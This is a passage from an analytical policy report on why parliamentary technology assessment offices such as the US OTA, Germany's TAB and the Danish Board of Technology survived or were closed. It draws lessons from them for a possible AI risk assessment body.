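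Republicans also had a more general reason to feel that OTA leaned against them. Democrats controlled the House for all of OTA's existence before 1995, so Democratic chairs decided much of what it studied. Even a fair study can help one party if that party picks the question. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) reports that Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at OTA, still thinks the missile-defence work got the office into trouble. It also quotes two journalists who say the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, "particularly despised" the office.

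Gingrich's dislike of OTA probably mattered, since the House leadership fought hard against the amendment to save it. Yet Packard, who led the public attack on OTA, said that it had "done a good job". The amendment passed a Republican House with the help of conservatives such as Henry Hyde, who called for "an objective, scholarly source of information". Suspicion of bias may have motivated some of those who closed OTA, but many other Republicans trusted its work.

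The budget numbers fit a symbolic cut much better than a necessary one. OTA cost $22 million, while the House bill totalled $1.7 billion. Fazio pointed out that the bill was already $26 million below its spending limit, so the House could have kept OTA in full without exceeding it. The same bill gave the Botanic Garden in Washington an extra $7 million, largely for renovation. Houghton's compromise would have saved the same amount by shrinking OTA. But closing an agency is easier to publicize than trimming one, and Packard described the bill as proof that Congress could "downsize".

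That explains why Republicans wanted to close an agency, but not why they chose OTA. The Federation of American Scientists, which wants to revive OTA, argues that they chose it because too few members had ever used it. The rules on requests made this likely, since a committee chair might get a two-year study from OTA while a new member with a question about telecommunications had to go elsewhere. In 1995 the chairs who had commissioned the earlier studies lost their posts, and the House didn't appoint its six members to OTA's board for the new Congress. The 220 votes show that many members valued the office, but voting for it took little effort, and few of them needed OTA to do their own jobs.

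Neutrality may have made this worse. A report that sets out four options instead of recommending one doesn't gain allies among the people who want a particular policy, so nobody has a reason to fight for it. According to Kunkle, OTA had to avoid controversy to seem unbiased, but doing so made it nearly invisible and easier to mistake for the Congressional Research Service.

Still, a neutral OTA had some defenders. Republican senators such as Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens sponsored the Senate effort to save it, and they would hardly have done so for an office that campaigned for Democratic policies. OTA made powerful enemies the two times it was bolder, under Peterson and over missile defence. Neutrality probably kept the office open through the 1980s, even if it won few passionate supporters.

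In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber looked instead at the structure of Congress and linked experts' strategies to the institutions they serve. This helps explain OTA's caution, because it worked for many committees and both parties, any of which could turn against it. Cato Unbound quotes his judgement that OTA's contribution to policy was "not as well formalized or institutionalized as that of its sibling agencies". On this view, OTA's main weakness was that Congress could function without it.

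### Why the Congressional Budget Office survived

The obvious comparison is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which Congress created in 1974 during the same effort to rely less on the president's experts. CBO estimates what bills would cost, and Congress uses these estimates in its procedures.

In March 1995 President Clinton signed the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, which discourages Congress from imposing duties on state and local governments without paying for them. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has to estimate whether a bill would cost those governments at least $50 million nationwide. If it would, a member can raise a point of order, a formal objection that the chamber must deal with before continuing with the bill. This automatic trigger is procedural, since a majority can still pass the bill.

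On 22 June, straight after voting 220–204 to cut OTA by a third, the House debated an amendment to give CBO another $1.1 million for this work. One supporter warned that without the money the new law would have "no teeth". The amendment passed by 260 to 159 within about half an hour of the OTA vote, according to the Congressional Record. Many opponents objected mainly to taking the money from the American Folklife Center, a national archive of songs and stories. Fazio, who led the opposition, himself thought that CBO needed at least $2.5 million.

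This supports Bimber's point. Members who wanted the mandates law to work had to fund the office that produced its estimates, whereas no law needed OTA to work. But the two offices differed in other ways that could also explain why Congress kept CBO and abolished OTA. Republicans had promoted the mandates law, so they already wanted these estimates, and CBO's formal role was partly a result of that demand. CBO also answers a narrower question. Members can argue about a cost estimate, but they know what it is for and when they will need it, while an OTA report might cover the whole future of an industry.

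The Congressional Research Service doesn't fit the theory well. It had no comparable power over procedure, yet nobody in the 1995 debate proposed closing it. Any member could ask it for help and get a quick answer. Its survival suggests that advisers don't need a formal role if enough politicians find them useful every week. OTA had neither a formal role nor enough regular users in Congress.

A more recent case shows that a legal duty can protect a particular task, even if it doesn't prevent politicians from proposing drastic cuts to an agency's budget. In 2025, House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by 49%. According to Duffany, Gene Dodaro, who then led the agency, warned that his staff would have to drop studies requested by committees and turn to work required by law. He also said he would curtail investment in science and technology.

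This suggests that a modest procedural role could make an AI assessment body harder to abolish without letting its experts ban a product. But stronger powers wouldn't necessarily protect it more. Members of Congress could use CBO's estimates to object to a bill, but they still made the decision. A body that could stop a product launch might gain determined enemies as well as dependable users, and the history of OTA and CBO can't show whether it would.

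### Attempts to bring the office back

Congress withdrew OTA's money but never repealed the 1972 Act. It could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board and advisory council. Instead, it gradually built a replacement inside GAO. GAO did a trial study in 2002 on using biometrics at the border and then produced occasional assessments. In January 2019 it set up a unit called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, which started with 49 staff, with plans to grow to as many as 140.

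Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) says OTA's rise and fall shaped GAO's new technology unit, and GAO has tried to avoid the old office's slowness. The unit published close to forty full assessments between 2019 and September 2025. It also publishes "Spotlights", short explainers that its staff can write quickly, such as a two-page guide to AI agents from September 2025. GAO told Duffany that it could meet almost any congressional need in science and technology. Critics want a separate office with its own budget line, partly because cuts to GAO also threaten its technology staff.

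OTA came closest to returning in 2019, when the House included $6 million for it in a spending bill, but the Senate removed the money. A study of scientific advice that year, which Congress had ordered from the National Academy of Public Administration, didn't evaluate reopening OTA. Michael McCord, a member of the study's panel, said that Congress's choice not to reopen OTA for 25 years raised doubts about whether it would sustain a new office. Supporters in the House introduced a revival bill in three successive Congresses, but its cosponsors fell from 51 to 31 and then to 11. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats again asked for $6 million.

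AI has given the campaign a new argument. In autumn 2026, *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) and *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (Tudor, 2026) both argued for a revival. On 29 October 2026, four Democrats and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. Its lead sponsor, Mark Takano, used almost the same words as Mosher had in 1972 when he said that Congress could not "continue flying blind into the future" (Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026).

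The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service, so the sponsors have paid attention to the old complaints about slowness and duplication. Scientists and engineers could join its staff for up to a year while on leave from universities, research groups or industry. But Will (2026) notes in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that the bill does not specify any funding. The bill also sets a deadline for the experts to answer Congress but still wouldn't require Congress to respond to their findings.

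NSCEB, a commission on biotechnology that Congress set up, has drafted two alternatives and is offering at least one of them to potential sponsors. NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would establish GAO's technology unit in law for ten years and give it $13.4 million a year. The unit's director would have to tell members at the start of each Congress which technologies it could analyse for them, which might help with low demand. NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a science and technology adviser for Congress, as the National Academy of Public Administration recommended in 2019.

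The Takano bill will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats have provided most of the support for reviving the office, and they will control both houses of the new Congress. That should help, but the revival bill made no progress when they controlled both houses in 2021 and 2022.

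## How do European parliamentary technology offices keep their credibility?

Most European parliamentary technology offices keep their credibility by dividing the work between politicians and experts. Politicians from rival parties help choose the questions, and the experts answer them without taking political instructions. The main exception is France, where members of parliament write the reports themselves. This division of work is easier to maintain because nobody has to act on the reports. A party that dislikes a report can ignore it, so the party has little reason to attack the office.

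### Four ways to run an office

German politicians began arguing about a technology office in 1973, the year after Congress created OTA. In 1989 the parties still had three different plans, according to a review of the office by the Bundestag (2002), the lower house of the German parliament. The governing Christian Democrats and Free Democrats wanted to hire an outside research institute. The Social Democrats wanted about fifteen scientists on parliament's own staff, and the Greens wanted a foundation that politicians and outside experts would lead together. The governing parties had the votes, so Germany hired an institute.

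*TA Practices in Europe* (Ganzevles and van Est, 2012) classifies Europe's parliamentary technology offices by who takes part in running them. Parliament dominates in France, while parliament and scientists share the work in Germany and Britain. In the Netherlands and Switzerland, the government and groups from wider society are also involved.

| | OPECST (France) | TAB (Germany) | POST (United Kingdom) | Rathenau Instituut (Netherlands) |
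|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses topics | The leadership of either chamber, or a committee | Members from every party group, by consensus | A board of politicians, scientists and officials | The institute's own board |
| Who writes | Members of parliament, with staff support | Scientists at an outside institute | Staff and doctoral students | The institute's researchers |
| Who reviews | The office's other members, with scientific advisers | Outside experts, then politicians | Outside experts | Outside experts |
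| Who approves publication | The office's members, by vote | Parliament's research committee | The office, under its board | The institute |
| Who pays, and for how long | Both chambers, with no end date | The Bundestag, under five-year contracts | Both Houses, permanently since 2001 | The education ministry, with no end date |
| Does it make recommendations? | Yes | Usually only options | No | Yes |

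"No end date" is not a guarantee, as the Danish and Flemish offices found when they lost their public funding.

The French office, OPECST, consists of 18 deputies and 18 senators, with seats shared among the parties to reflect their strength. Under the 1983 law that created it, the office appoints one or more of its own members as rapporteurs, the people responsible for a report. They hold hearings, visit sites and can demand documents from state bodies, though not military secrets. The whole office then votes on whether to publish the report. In November 2024, a deputy from the far-right National Rally and two senators, one conservative and one Socialist, presented a report on generative AI with eighteen recommendations.

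Elected politicians write OPECST's reports, so nobody can complain that unelected experts are making policy. Readers also have some reason to trust a text that political opponents have signed. But the same people judge the evidence and decide what to do about it, which the Red Book warned against. Readers can't easily check whether the authors softened a finding to reach a deal.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), a small unit inside parliament, started in 1989 with charitable money. Staff and doctoral students on placements of about three months write most of its briefings, which usually run to four pages, and outside experts check the drafts. POST doesn't make recommendations, so members can quote a briefing without seeming to take sides. The short format also helps the office avoid controversy because it leaves little room for contested judgements, but it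 limits how deeply the writers can examine a risk.

The Rathenau Instituut has more freedom. The Dutch government set it up in 1986, and its board adopts a work programme every two years. Parliament can ask it for a study, as the Senate did in 2014 on the ethics of digital technology, but the institute can also start studies and publish the results without politicians' permission. It also tries to reach the public. Ganzevles and van Est describe how its research on the global trade in human body material led to a book and a television documentary. By contrast, a staff member at TAB, the German office, told them that it would not put on a "technology theatre play" in the next ten or fifteen years.

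The European Parliament's office, STOA, usually hires outside authors for each study. This lets it pick specialists, but the pool is fairly small. STOA's 2021 study of deepfakes, for example, included authors from the Rathenau Instituut and from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), which runs TAB. Reports from different European offices may therefore share authors, so it helps to check who wrote them before counting their agreement as independent confirmation.

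TA-SWISS, the Swiss office, also commissions outside teams and appoints a separate group to follow each project and comment on the drafts. In a comparison of technology offices, the Swiss Academies argue that assessors need to be independent of science as well as politics. Researchers may have their own stake in a technology, for example if their grants depend on its promise.

Publishing reports also helps an office keep its credibility, because it lets outsiders check the work. According to TAB's *Parliamentary Technology Assessment in Europe*, the Catalan parliament's advisory board has nine politicians and nine representatives of scientific institutions. It sends reports to members but lets the institutions that wrote them decide whether to publish them.

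### Who controls what in Germany

TAB, the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag, has the most elaborate division of powers. On the political side, the Bundestag's research committee appoints a group of rapporteurs with at least one member from each party group. Unlike the French rapporteurs, they supervise the reports rather than write them. TAB's *Constructive working meeting with the rapporteurs group on Technology Assessment* (2025) lists six current members, ranging from the far-right AfD to The Left.

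Only Bundestag committees and party groups can propose a study to TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office. According to the Bundestag's 2002 review, this rule is meant to ensure that more than one member supports an expensive project. TAB's scientists advise on whether each proposal is feasible, and the rapporteurs then agree on a list by consensus, so any party can block a topic. TAB receives far more requests than it can handle. In one round that Ganzevles and van Est describe, it combined more than thirty questions into thirteen topics, but half of the members' questions were still left out because the office lacked staff and money.

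In its activity report for 2024 and 2025, TAB (2026) says the rapporteurs met nine times in 2024 and chose twelve topics, enough to fill the programme into 2026. One of the new studies examines how AI and biotechnology together could help biological weapons spread, and how research rules, regulation and international cooperation could prevent this. The earlier example of a 15% warning involved the same danger, but here no law ties any consequence to TAB's findings.

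KIT names TAB's head with the committee's agreement. The head alone hires the staff and is responsible for the findings. Neither KIT nor the Bundestag may tell the scientists what to conclude. The Bundestag put TAB outside its administration partly to keep parties from influencing the office's staffing. TAB's *Working method* requires the scientists to disclose and justify their assumptions and value judgements, which partly addresses the concern in the Red Book about choices that readers can't see.

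The ban on KIT instructing TAB matters because KIT has its own interests. It is one of Germany's main centres for nuclear fusion research, and was still a nuclear research centre when it got the TAB contract in 1990. Yet TAB recently concluded in a short study that nobody can foresee fusion making a relevant contribution to Germany's energy transition and climate goals. One such finding doesn't prove that TAB's scientists are always free of pressure, but KIT would be unlikely to have chosen this conclusion if it were steering TAB's work.

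Politicians have more leverage over the contract. KIT's *Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2023) says that after a competition, the committee voted unanimously to let KIT run TAB until 31 August 2028. The budget was about €2.6 million a year, including money for partner institutes and outside experts. A committee that disliked TAB's findings could in theory choose somebody else in 2028, but KIT and its predecessor have run the office since 1990, and TAB has had only two heads in that time. This long tenure probably makes the scientists less anxious about the next contract, though it also means no competitor has shown whether it could do better.

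The committee has to accept every final report. Under the procedure in the 2002 review, it checks whether the scientists covered the agreed topics and whether committees can use the results and policy options. It can also add its own foreword. These rules don't allow the committee to order a different finding. But the rapporteurs read and comment on the draft before publication, and they decide by consensus, so any party can hold up a report over its wording.

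### The deepfakes study, from request to publication

An example of this procedure applied to AI is TAB's study of deepfakes, which are convincing AI-generated images, recordings or videos of events that never happened. The Bundestag's committee on digital affairs proposed the study, and the research committee commissioned it. The study was meant to give a short overview of the technology, its uses and especially the law.

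Work began in 2022. TAB hired two law professors, Christoph Busch and Jan Oster, who delivered an opinion on the state of the law in June 2023. A new team then took over the project and didn't analyse the opinion until 2024. The law had changed by then, so TAB asked another legal scholar, Johannes Härtlein, to comment on the draft at the end of 2024.

After Germany's early election in 2025, the new parliament formed its research committee in May, and the rapporteurs didn't resume their monthly meetings until September. TAB updated the text in August to cover the main recent developments. The committee approved it on 17 December, according to TAB's *Deepfakes*, and the report appeared as an official parliamentary paper on 30 January 2026.

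The chair and five rapporteurs signed the foreword to the Bundestag's *Rechtliche und gesellschaftliche Herausforderungen und Potenziale von Deepfakes* (2026). They note that some members of the Bundestag have been the subject of deepfakes. They praise the study as a sound basis for debate but don't propose a law. The scientists' text follows under the scientists' names, so readers can tell it apart from what the politicians wrote.

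The scientists found that German law has no explicit rules on deepfakes and leaves gaps, especially for sexualised deepfakes of adults. They set out possible responses, such as better detection, ways to verify authentic recordings, changes to the law and voluntary commitments by political parties. They also warned that legislators should weigh any regulation carefully, because the technology has legitimate uses and the state would be intervening in public debate. Members for and against a new criminal offence could therefore both cite the findings.

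The process took more than three years, although TAB offers this format for needs that arise at short notice. In that time, the EU adopted transparency rules for deepfakes in its AI Act, and the United States passed a federal law on pornographic deepfakes. According to the published account, staff changes caused part of the delay. It mentions no political dispute, so reaching consensus was probably not the main problem. Still, an AI risk assessment body would struggle to give timely warnings if it lost a year whenever a project leader left or an election intervened.

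### What happens when a party objects to a draft

The rapporteurs disagreed openly during an older study. In 2008 four members of the Bundestag's interior committee, each from a different party group, wanted to know how Germany would cope with a long and widespread power cut. The committee backed them unanimously, and TAB spent more than two years on the work, with €160,000 for outside experts. Ganzevles and van Est reconstruct the process mainly from an interview with TAB's project manager, so their account gives the office's side.

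Early on, after consulting a spokesman for the members who had asked for the study, the team decided not to focus on nuclear power stations. They expected nuclear power to dominate the debate, since the parties were fighting about whether to phase it out, and they doubted that they could get reliable data on the plants' emergency plans. The decision kept the study manageable and acceptable to everyone, but it also meant that a report on what a blackout would do to the country passed over one of the most alarming possibilities.

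The rapporteurs received the draft just as the Fukushima nuclear disaster struck Japan in March 2011, and it reached the press before they had approved it. Some journalists used it to warn against a quick nuclear phase-out, others to argue for local renewable energy. One rapporteur then wanted the report to feature renewables more prominently and draw conclusions for an energy law that was under revision, but another strongly objected.

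The committee's chair called an extra meeting. TAB's team suggested slightly rewording what the account calls "critical sentences", and all the rapporteurs accepted the report without major changes to its content. They also recommended a public hearing, which took place that May and let each party group comment.

This is fairly good evidence that the consensus rule protects the scientists. A single party could not push its preferred conclusion into the text, because its rivals had to agree. In its 2010 evaluation, which Ganzevles and van Est quote, the Bundestag wanted to keep this cross-party control "at all costs". But the scientists still adjusted their wording to satisfy politicians, and they very likely anticipate such objections when they write. The resulting compromise over emphasis worked because both sides could accept a few softer or sharper sentences in a document that did not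 commit them to anything.

### How much influence do the offices have?

Bundestag committees can't ignore a TAB report. Once the Bundestag has issued a report as an official paper, its council of elders, which organises parliamentary business, decides which committees should give an opinion. Those committees have to put the report on their agenda and reply to the lead committee, which then prepares a recommendation for the full chamber. The Bundestag has imposed this duty to respond on itself, but the duty is weak, since a committee can meet it by replying that it has taken note of the report. Ganzevles and van Est say that the conclusions are usually modest, such as a request that the government consider the issues.

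The Bundestag's data handbook (2025) records which committees took the lead on TAB reports. Between 1991 and March 2022, specialist committees, such as those for agriculture, health and the economy, led in 51 of 90 cases, and the research committee led in the other 39. The reports therefore circulate well beyond the members who supervise the office, something OTA struggled to achieve. But these figures can't show whether the reports changed anyone's mind.

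Ganzevles and van Est collect several cases that come closer to showing influence. After TAB reported on geothermal electricity in 2003, Social Democrats and Greens used its work in a motion that the Bundestag debated together with a renewable energy bill. All the party groups drew on a report about nanotechnology for their own motions, and several members later said the report had inspired government research programmes. The government quoted a report on genetically modified crops at length in an official review of its genetic engineering law.

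In two of these cases, the account refers to TAB's "recommendations", although the office usually offers only options. The difference may be small in practice. If a study lists funding as one way to fill a research gap, a minister who wants to spend the money can treat that option as advice.

None of these cases shows that a law would have been different without TAB. The Greens already supported renewable energy, and nanotechnology was fashionable enough in 2003 to attract public money without TAB's help. Most of the examples come from the Bundestag's own evaluation, and the Bundestag had little reason to discuss reports that nobody used. KIT was also a partner in the project that produced *TA Practices in Europe*. The interviews are somewhat more reassuring because they include people outside the office. A representative of an environmental group called TAB the only unbiased source in the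 fight over genetic engineering, and a science journalist also praised its neutrality. But a handful of interviews can't replace a survey of members that includes those who never open a report.

Even TAB's supporters make modest claims about its influence. One insider said that there were no impacts "like an earthquake" and that a report doesn't lead directly to a bill. The committee's chair at the time used the reports for speeches, panel discussions and parliamentary motions, but she acknowledged that some excellent ones had no visible effect. The deepfakes study is too recent to judge. TAB's project page links to a May 2026 article about a new law on deepfakes, but this doesn't show that legislators used the study.

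In 1990 the French government suspended its search for a place to bury nuclear waste after fierce local protests, and parliament's technology assessment office, OPECST, took up the question. Its rapporteur, the Socialist deputy Christian Bataille, published his report that December. A year later parliament passed a law that called for fifteen years of research before any decision on permanent disposal. Bataille steered the bill through the National Assembly, and the French still call it the Bataille law.

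Bataille's influence on the law was about as direct as it could be, but it is weak evidence for the power of expert advice. He could put his conclusions into law because he was a legislator in the governing party. A scientist at TAB or POST with the same conclusions would have had to find a legislator like him. The case mostly supports involving politicians early, so that at least one of them wants to use the results.

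### Which safeguards would survive binding powers?

Suppose TAB's study of AI and biological weapons produced the 15% estimate from the earlier example, and that figure automatically triggered restrictions on AI companies. Under the consensus rule, any party that opposed the restrictions could block them by refusing to accept the report. The Bundestag could switch to majority voting, but the governing parties would then decide which findings took effect. A binding body would probably have to publish its findings without politicians' prior approval, and TAB would lose the procedure that now gives every party a reason to defend it.

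Compromises over wording would also stop working. The rapporteurs in the blackout dispute could agree on slightly different sentences, but rewording can't change which side of a legal threshold an estimate falls on. The scientists would have to refuse any change to the estimate, however small. They also couldn't leave out the most divisive part of the subject, as the blackout team did with nuclear power, because that part might contain the danger the law was written to address.

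TAB already has trouble getting information from companies at times. During the blackout study, Deutsche Telekom declined to give details of its emergency planning, and other companies also cited business secrets. The team got some of what it needed through the federal office for information security, because it had built good relations there. A binding body would need legal power to demand documents from companies. Even OPECST's rapporteurs can demand them only from state bodies.

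A body with binding powers could keep several of these safeguards. It could still let its head choose the staff, forbid instructions from politicians and its host institute, send drafts to outside reviewers and disclose its assumptions. The five-year contract would be riskier for such a body, because a government that disliked what a finding required might look for a more agreeable institute at the next renewal. Longer terms or a cross-party vote on the choice would make sense.

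The other designs would run into different problems. A comply-or-explain rule would force POST to make recommendations, so members of parliament could no longer treat its briefings as neutral background. The Rathenau Instituut already makes recommendations and publishes without political approval, so it would need fewer changes, but it gets its money from a ministry that its findings might bind. OPECST's authors are elected, which would give them the best claim to set rules, but they can already propose laws, and giving their reports legal force would let 36 members make decisions that should belong to the whole parliament.

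TAB has also never had to issue urgent warnings. According to the Bundestag's 2002 review, its aim was not to give early warning of technological risks, and it was meant to weigh opportunities and risks together. TAB has since added early detection, with regular scans for new technologies from 2013 and a separate programme on threats to infrastructure from 2024, but the resulting short profiles and reports go through the same consensus procedure. Its reputation for balance rests mainly on studies that did not require anyone to decide quickly whether a danger was real.

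A stronger duty to respond to reports from TAB, the Bundestag's technology assessment office, would disturb the German system much less than a rule that its findings automatically trigger action. Committees already have to put TAB's reports on their agendas, and the parties have still kept the consensus rule. The Bundestag could also require a minister to answer each report in writing within sixty days. Parties might then fight harder over what TAB studies, since a report could embarrass the government, but no party would have to block a finding to keep a product on the market.

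## Why were the Danish and Flemish offices closed, and what does neutrality cost?

In autumn 2011 the politicians who controlled the technology offices of Denmark and of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, decided to close them. The Danish parties wanted the money for research grants, and the Flemish parliament decided that it shouldn't be paying for research. Neither closure seems to have been due to poor work. Both offices had admirers, but few were politicians with a reason to defend them. Some scholars partly blame the closures on the offices' claim to be neutral, while others think no such office could work for rival parties without that claim.

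### Denmark's citizen panels and the 2012 budget

Denmark set up a temporary technology board in 1986, and a 1995 Act replaced it with a permanent one, the Danish Board of Technology. Under the Act, the Board had to favour methods that involve ordinary citizens directly. Its best-known method was the consensus conference, in which a panel of lay people questions experts and then agrees on a statement for policymakers. The Board also ran a worldwide citizen consultation on global warming.

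The Danish parliament's 2012 bill to repeal the Act, *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet*, reprints the old rules. The research minister appointed the chair and ten other governors, seven of them nominated by outside bodies such as trade unions, employers and local councils. Members of parliament could not be governors. The governors chose the Board's topics, and parliament and the government could only suggest some. These rules kept politicians from steering the work, but they gave the parties much less of a stake in it than the German parties have in TAB.

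On 15 November 2011 the centre-left government and five other parties, from the far left to the nationalist right, agreed to add 300 million kroner to a research reserve. They paid for part of this by ending the Board's yearly grant of 10.5 million kroner (about €1.4 million), which equalled 3.5% of the increase.

Folketinget (2012) compiled a list of the protests that followed. The journal Nature called the plan "ill-conceived", and 123 academics at three Danish universities signed a statement against it. NOAH, an environmental group, found it ironic that the government would involve no one in closing a body set up to involve citizens. In an open letter, EPTA (2011), the network of Europe's technology offices, described the Board as a leader in public participation. The director of the Flemish office signed the letter less than four weeks after the Flemish parliament had decided to close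 that office. *Statement for the parliamentary hearing on the possible closure* (Burchardt, Feist and colleagues, 2011) was a protest on behalf of every party group in the Bundestag.

The Board proposed to operate through 2012 on the 4.5 million kroner set aside for winding it up, while foreign experts evaluated its work. It had already asked for such an evaluation in 2010 and 2011. It also pointed out that the parties had agreed only to end its grant, not to repeal its Act, but Parliament repealed the Act anyway.

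The research minister, Morten Østergaard, said the closure was not a criticism of the Board's work. His written answer to parliament, Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser's *Svar på L 79* (2012), calls it a necessary change of priorities. In Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the committee members who examined the repeal bill praised the Board's independence, impartiality and fresh thinking, but recommended passing the bill unchanged.

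Ministers have reasons to be polite about a body they are closing, but the Board's own explanation doesn't mention complaints about quality either. In the Danish entry in EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, the Board blames a decade of "block politics", in which left and right talked less and so had less use for independent assessments. Requests for parliamentary hearings had dropped sharply over five years. The Board was also better known abroad than at home, and its admirers in Berlin and Barcelona couldn't vote in Denmark. Delvenne, Charlier and colleagues cite the researcher Maja Horst's observation that many Danes seemed not to know the Board existed, in *De- and Re-Institutionalizing Technology Assessment in Contemporary Knowledge-Based Economies*.

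### An adviser that must find customers

The repeal took effect in June 2012, and the Board continued as a private, non-profit foundation. The state offered 300,000 kroner in capital and up to 3 million more to cover expected losses. According to the ministry's *Aktstykke nr. 65* (2012), an auditor had warned that the foundation would not survive its first two years without the extra money. But Østergaard (2012), in *Svar på L 79*, ruled out a permanent grant because the closure was meant to free money for research. Parliament and the parties could still hire the foundation.

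The new body was more independent in one respect, because under its draft statutes the minister no longer appointed anyone to its governing board. A council of interested organisations, the staff and EPTA would choose most of the members, who would then elect a chair.

As a foundation, the Board lost the freedom to study something simply because its governors thought it important. It had foreseen this and urged parliament to consider whether it should keep a public grant for starting its own projects. The foundation planned rules to stop paying customers from influencing its conclusions, but such rules can't make anyone pay for a study that nobody wants. An AI risk assessment body with the same business model would be in an awkward position, since AI companies could easily afford its services but would have little reason to order an investigation of their own models.

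The foundation's link to parliament weakened too. Folketinget's *Beretning om en midlertidig ramme for et samarbejde med Fonden Teknologirådet* (2012) gave two members of parliament seats on the foundation's council until the end of 2013, mainly so that the foundation could stay in EPTA. Committees that wanted its help had to apply for money for each project. According to EPTA's *Denmark*, the foundation has been only an associate member since 2017. The foundation merged with another participation organisation in 2023 and now calls itself Democracy X.

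It has done better financially than the auditor feared. According to companydata.dk's *Fonden Democracy x*, its revenue reached 42.7 million kroner in 2023, four times the old state grant, then fell to 37 million in 2024, when it made a loss. It still often works with Danish members of parliament, but Denmark no longer pays anyone to warn parliament about technologies it hasn't asked about.

### Flanders separates advice from research

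The Flemish parliament opened its office in 2000 to advise members and encourage public debate. By 2010 the office was called the Institute Society and Technology, or IST. The Flemish entry in EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* describes its closure. In November 2010 the parliament's Bureau, which runs its affairs, set up a working group of politicians to review IST, a peace institute and a children's rights office. The Green representative left in May 2011, complaining that the group had too many prejudices and was rushing towards closures. On 24 October the Bureau decided that IST would stop work by the end of 2012.

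The decision separated IST's advice from its research. A committee of politicians and scientists, modelled on the one in Catalonia, could take over the advice. The research would leave parliament, on the principle that others should do whatever they could do better. This makes some sense, because a parliament can get advice without employing researchers, but its advisers then depend on what other people have chosen to study. Parliament dropped the idea of a committee within months. In July 2012 the Flemish government moved the research to VITO, a technological research institute, along with a significant part of IST's budget. Parliament's costs fell, but the public saved less than the closure might suggest.

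Delvenne and colleagues offer a political explanation. In the early 1980s the head of the Flemish government, Gaston Geens, launched a pro-business campaign to promote biotechnology, microelectronics and new materials. Socialist trade unions and a socialist member of parliament, Norbert De Batselier, objected that the campaign neglected the social effects. Geens gave way and agreed to a foundation for technology assessment, which employers and unions ran together. Socialists and Greens later led the effort to create the parliamentary office. Because of these origins, some politicians continued to see technology assessment as a project of the left.

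By 2011 the left had less influence. The 2009 regional election had moved the parliament to the right, and the economic crisis gave the new majority another reason to cut public institutions.

This explains why the Greens objected and why IST was vulnerable. But all the other parties approved the closure, including the socialists, who had helped create the office. The peace institute and the children's rights office survived the same review, even though peace research is not a favourite cause of the right. In Denmark, a centre-left government closed the Board with votes from the far left. IST's reputation for belonging to one side probably made it an easier target, but it would have been safer if that side had still wanted it.

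Events in Wallonia, Belgium's French-speaking region, also suggest that left-wing support is not enough. The Socialists and Greens promised a technology office in their 2009 election programmes and then governed together. Their ministers argued for about two years over whether it should serve Wallonia alone or French-speakers in Brussels too, and parliament dissolved in 2014 before passing the decree. Pierre Delvenne helped start the campaign for the office, so he knows the politics of Belgian technology assessment first-hand but also had a stake in it.

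### What the closures have in common

The table sets the three closures beside three offices that are still open.

| Office | Legal basis | Funding | Who supported it | What triggered closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA (United States) | Act of 1972 | Congress's own budget, voted yearly | Committee chairs who had ordered studies, and some members of both parties | A new majority wanted to cut Congress's budget |
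| Board of Technology (Denmark) | Act of 1995 | State grant, voted yearly | Foreign parliaments, academics, environmental groups | An all-party deal to fund research |
| IST (Flanders) | Institute of the Flemish parliament | Parliament's own budget | Socialists and Greens at first, only Greens at the end | A review of parliament's institutes |
| TAB (Germany) | Five-year contract with KIT | The Bundestag | All party groups, which choose its topics together | Still open |
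| OPECST (France) | Act of 1983 | Both chambers | The deputies and senators who write its reports | Still open |
| Rathenau Instituut (Netherlands) | Government decision of 1986 | Education ministry | The ministry, and a parliament that requests studies | Still open |

An Act of parliament doesn't guarantee an office's survival. OTA and the Danish Board each had one and were closed, while TAB has lasted since 1990 on renewable contracts. An office's organisation doesn't determine its survival either. Ganzevles and van Est put OTA in the same group as the German and British offices, because parliament and scientists shared control of all three. If the Danish committee meant what it wrote, good work also doesn't protect an office.

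It is much harder to say what does protect an office, because the offices differed in many ways at once and some of the survivors may never have faced a parliament looking for cuts. It may matter that politicians from rival parties regularly take part in the work in Germany and France, whereas Danish members of parliament could not sit on the Board. But OTA was closed even though its board was made up of politicians, split evenly between the parties.

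In all three closures, politicians wanted to cut spending and could close the office without disrupting anything they had to do. That fits Bimber's view of OTA as an adviser that Congress could function without. But none of these offices, including those still open, could bind anyone, so comparing them can't show whether more power would have saved the three or led to their closing sooner.

### Should an office admit that it is political?

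*Breaking the myth of neutrality* (Delvenne and Parotte, 2018) uses the closures of OTA and IST as evidence that neutrality doesn't work. The two Belgian researchers argue that technology assessment is a form of politics and that its practitioners should say so. An office that organises citizen panels has already taken the view that citizens should have more say over technology. Its reports may also prescribe how people should live, as when a European project on ageing urged policymakers to "establish a mentality and culture for volunteering". When an office is in danger, a record of neutrality doesn't stop opponents from calling it biased and gives nobody a strong reason to defend the office.

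Their remedy draws on the Belgian philosopher Chantal Mouffe, who thinks that reasoned discussion can never fully resolve political conflict. She wants democracies to turn enemies into adversaries, who fight over policy but accept each other's right to take part. Delvenne and Parotte want each office to work out its values, the future it hopes for and the practices it supports, and then ask which parties share them. The office could then seek support from its allies and openly oppose its adversaries.

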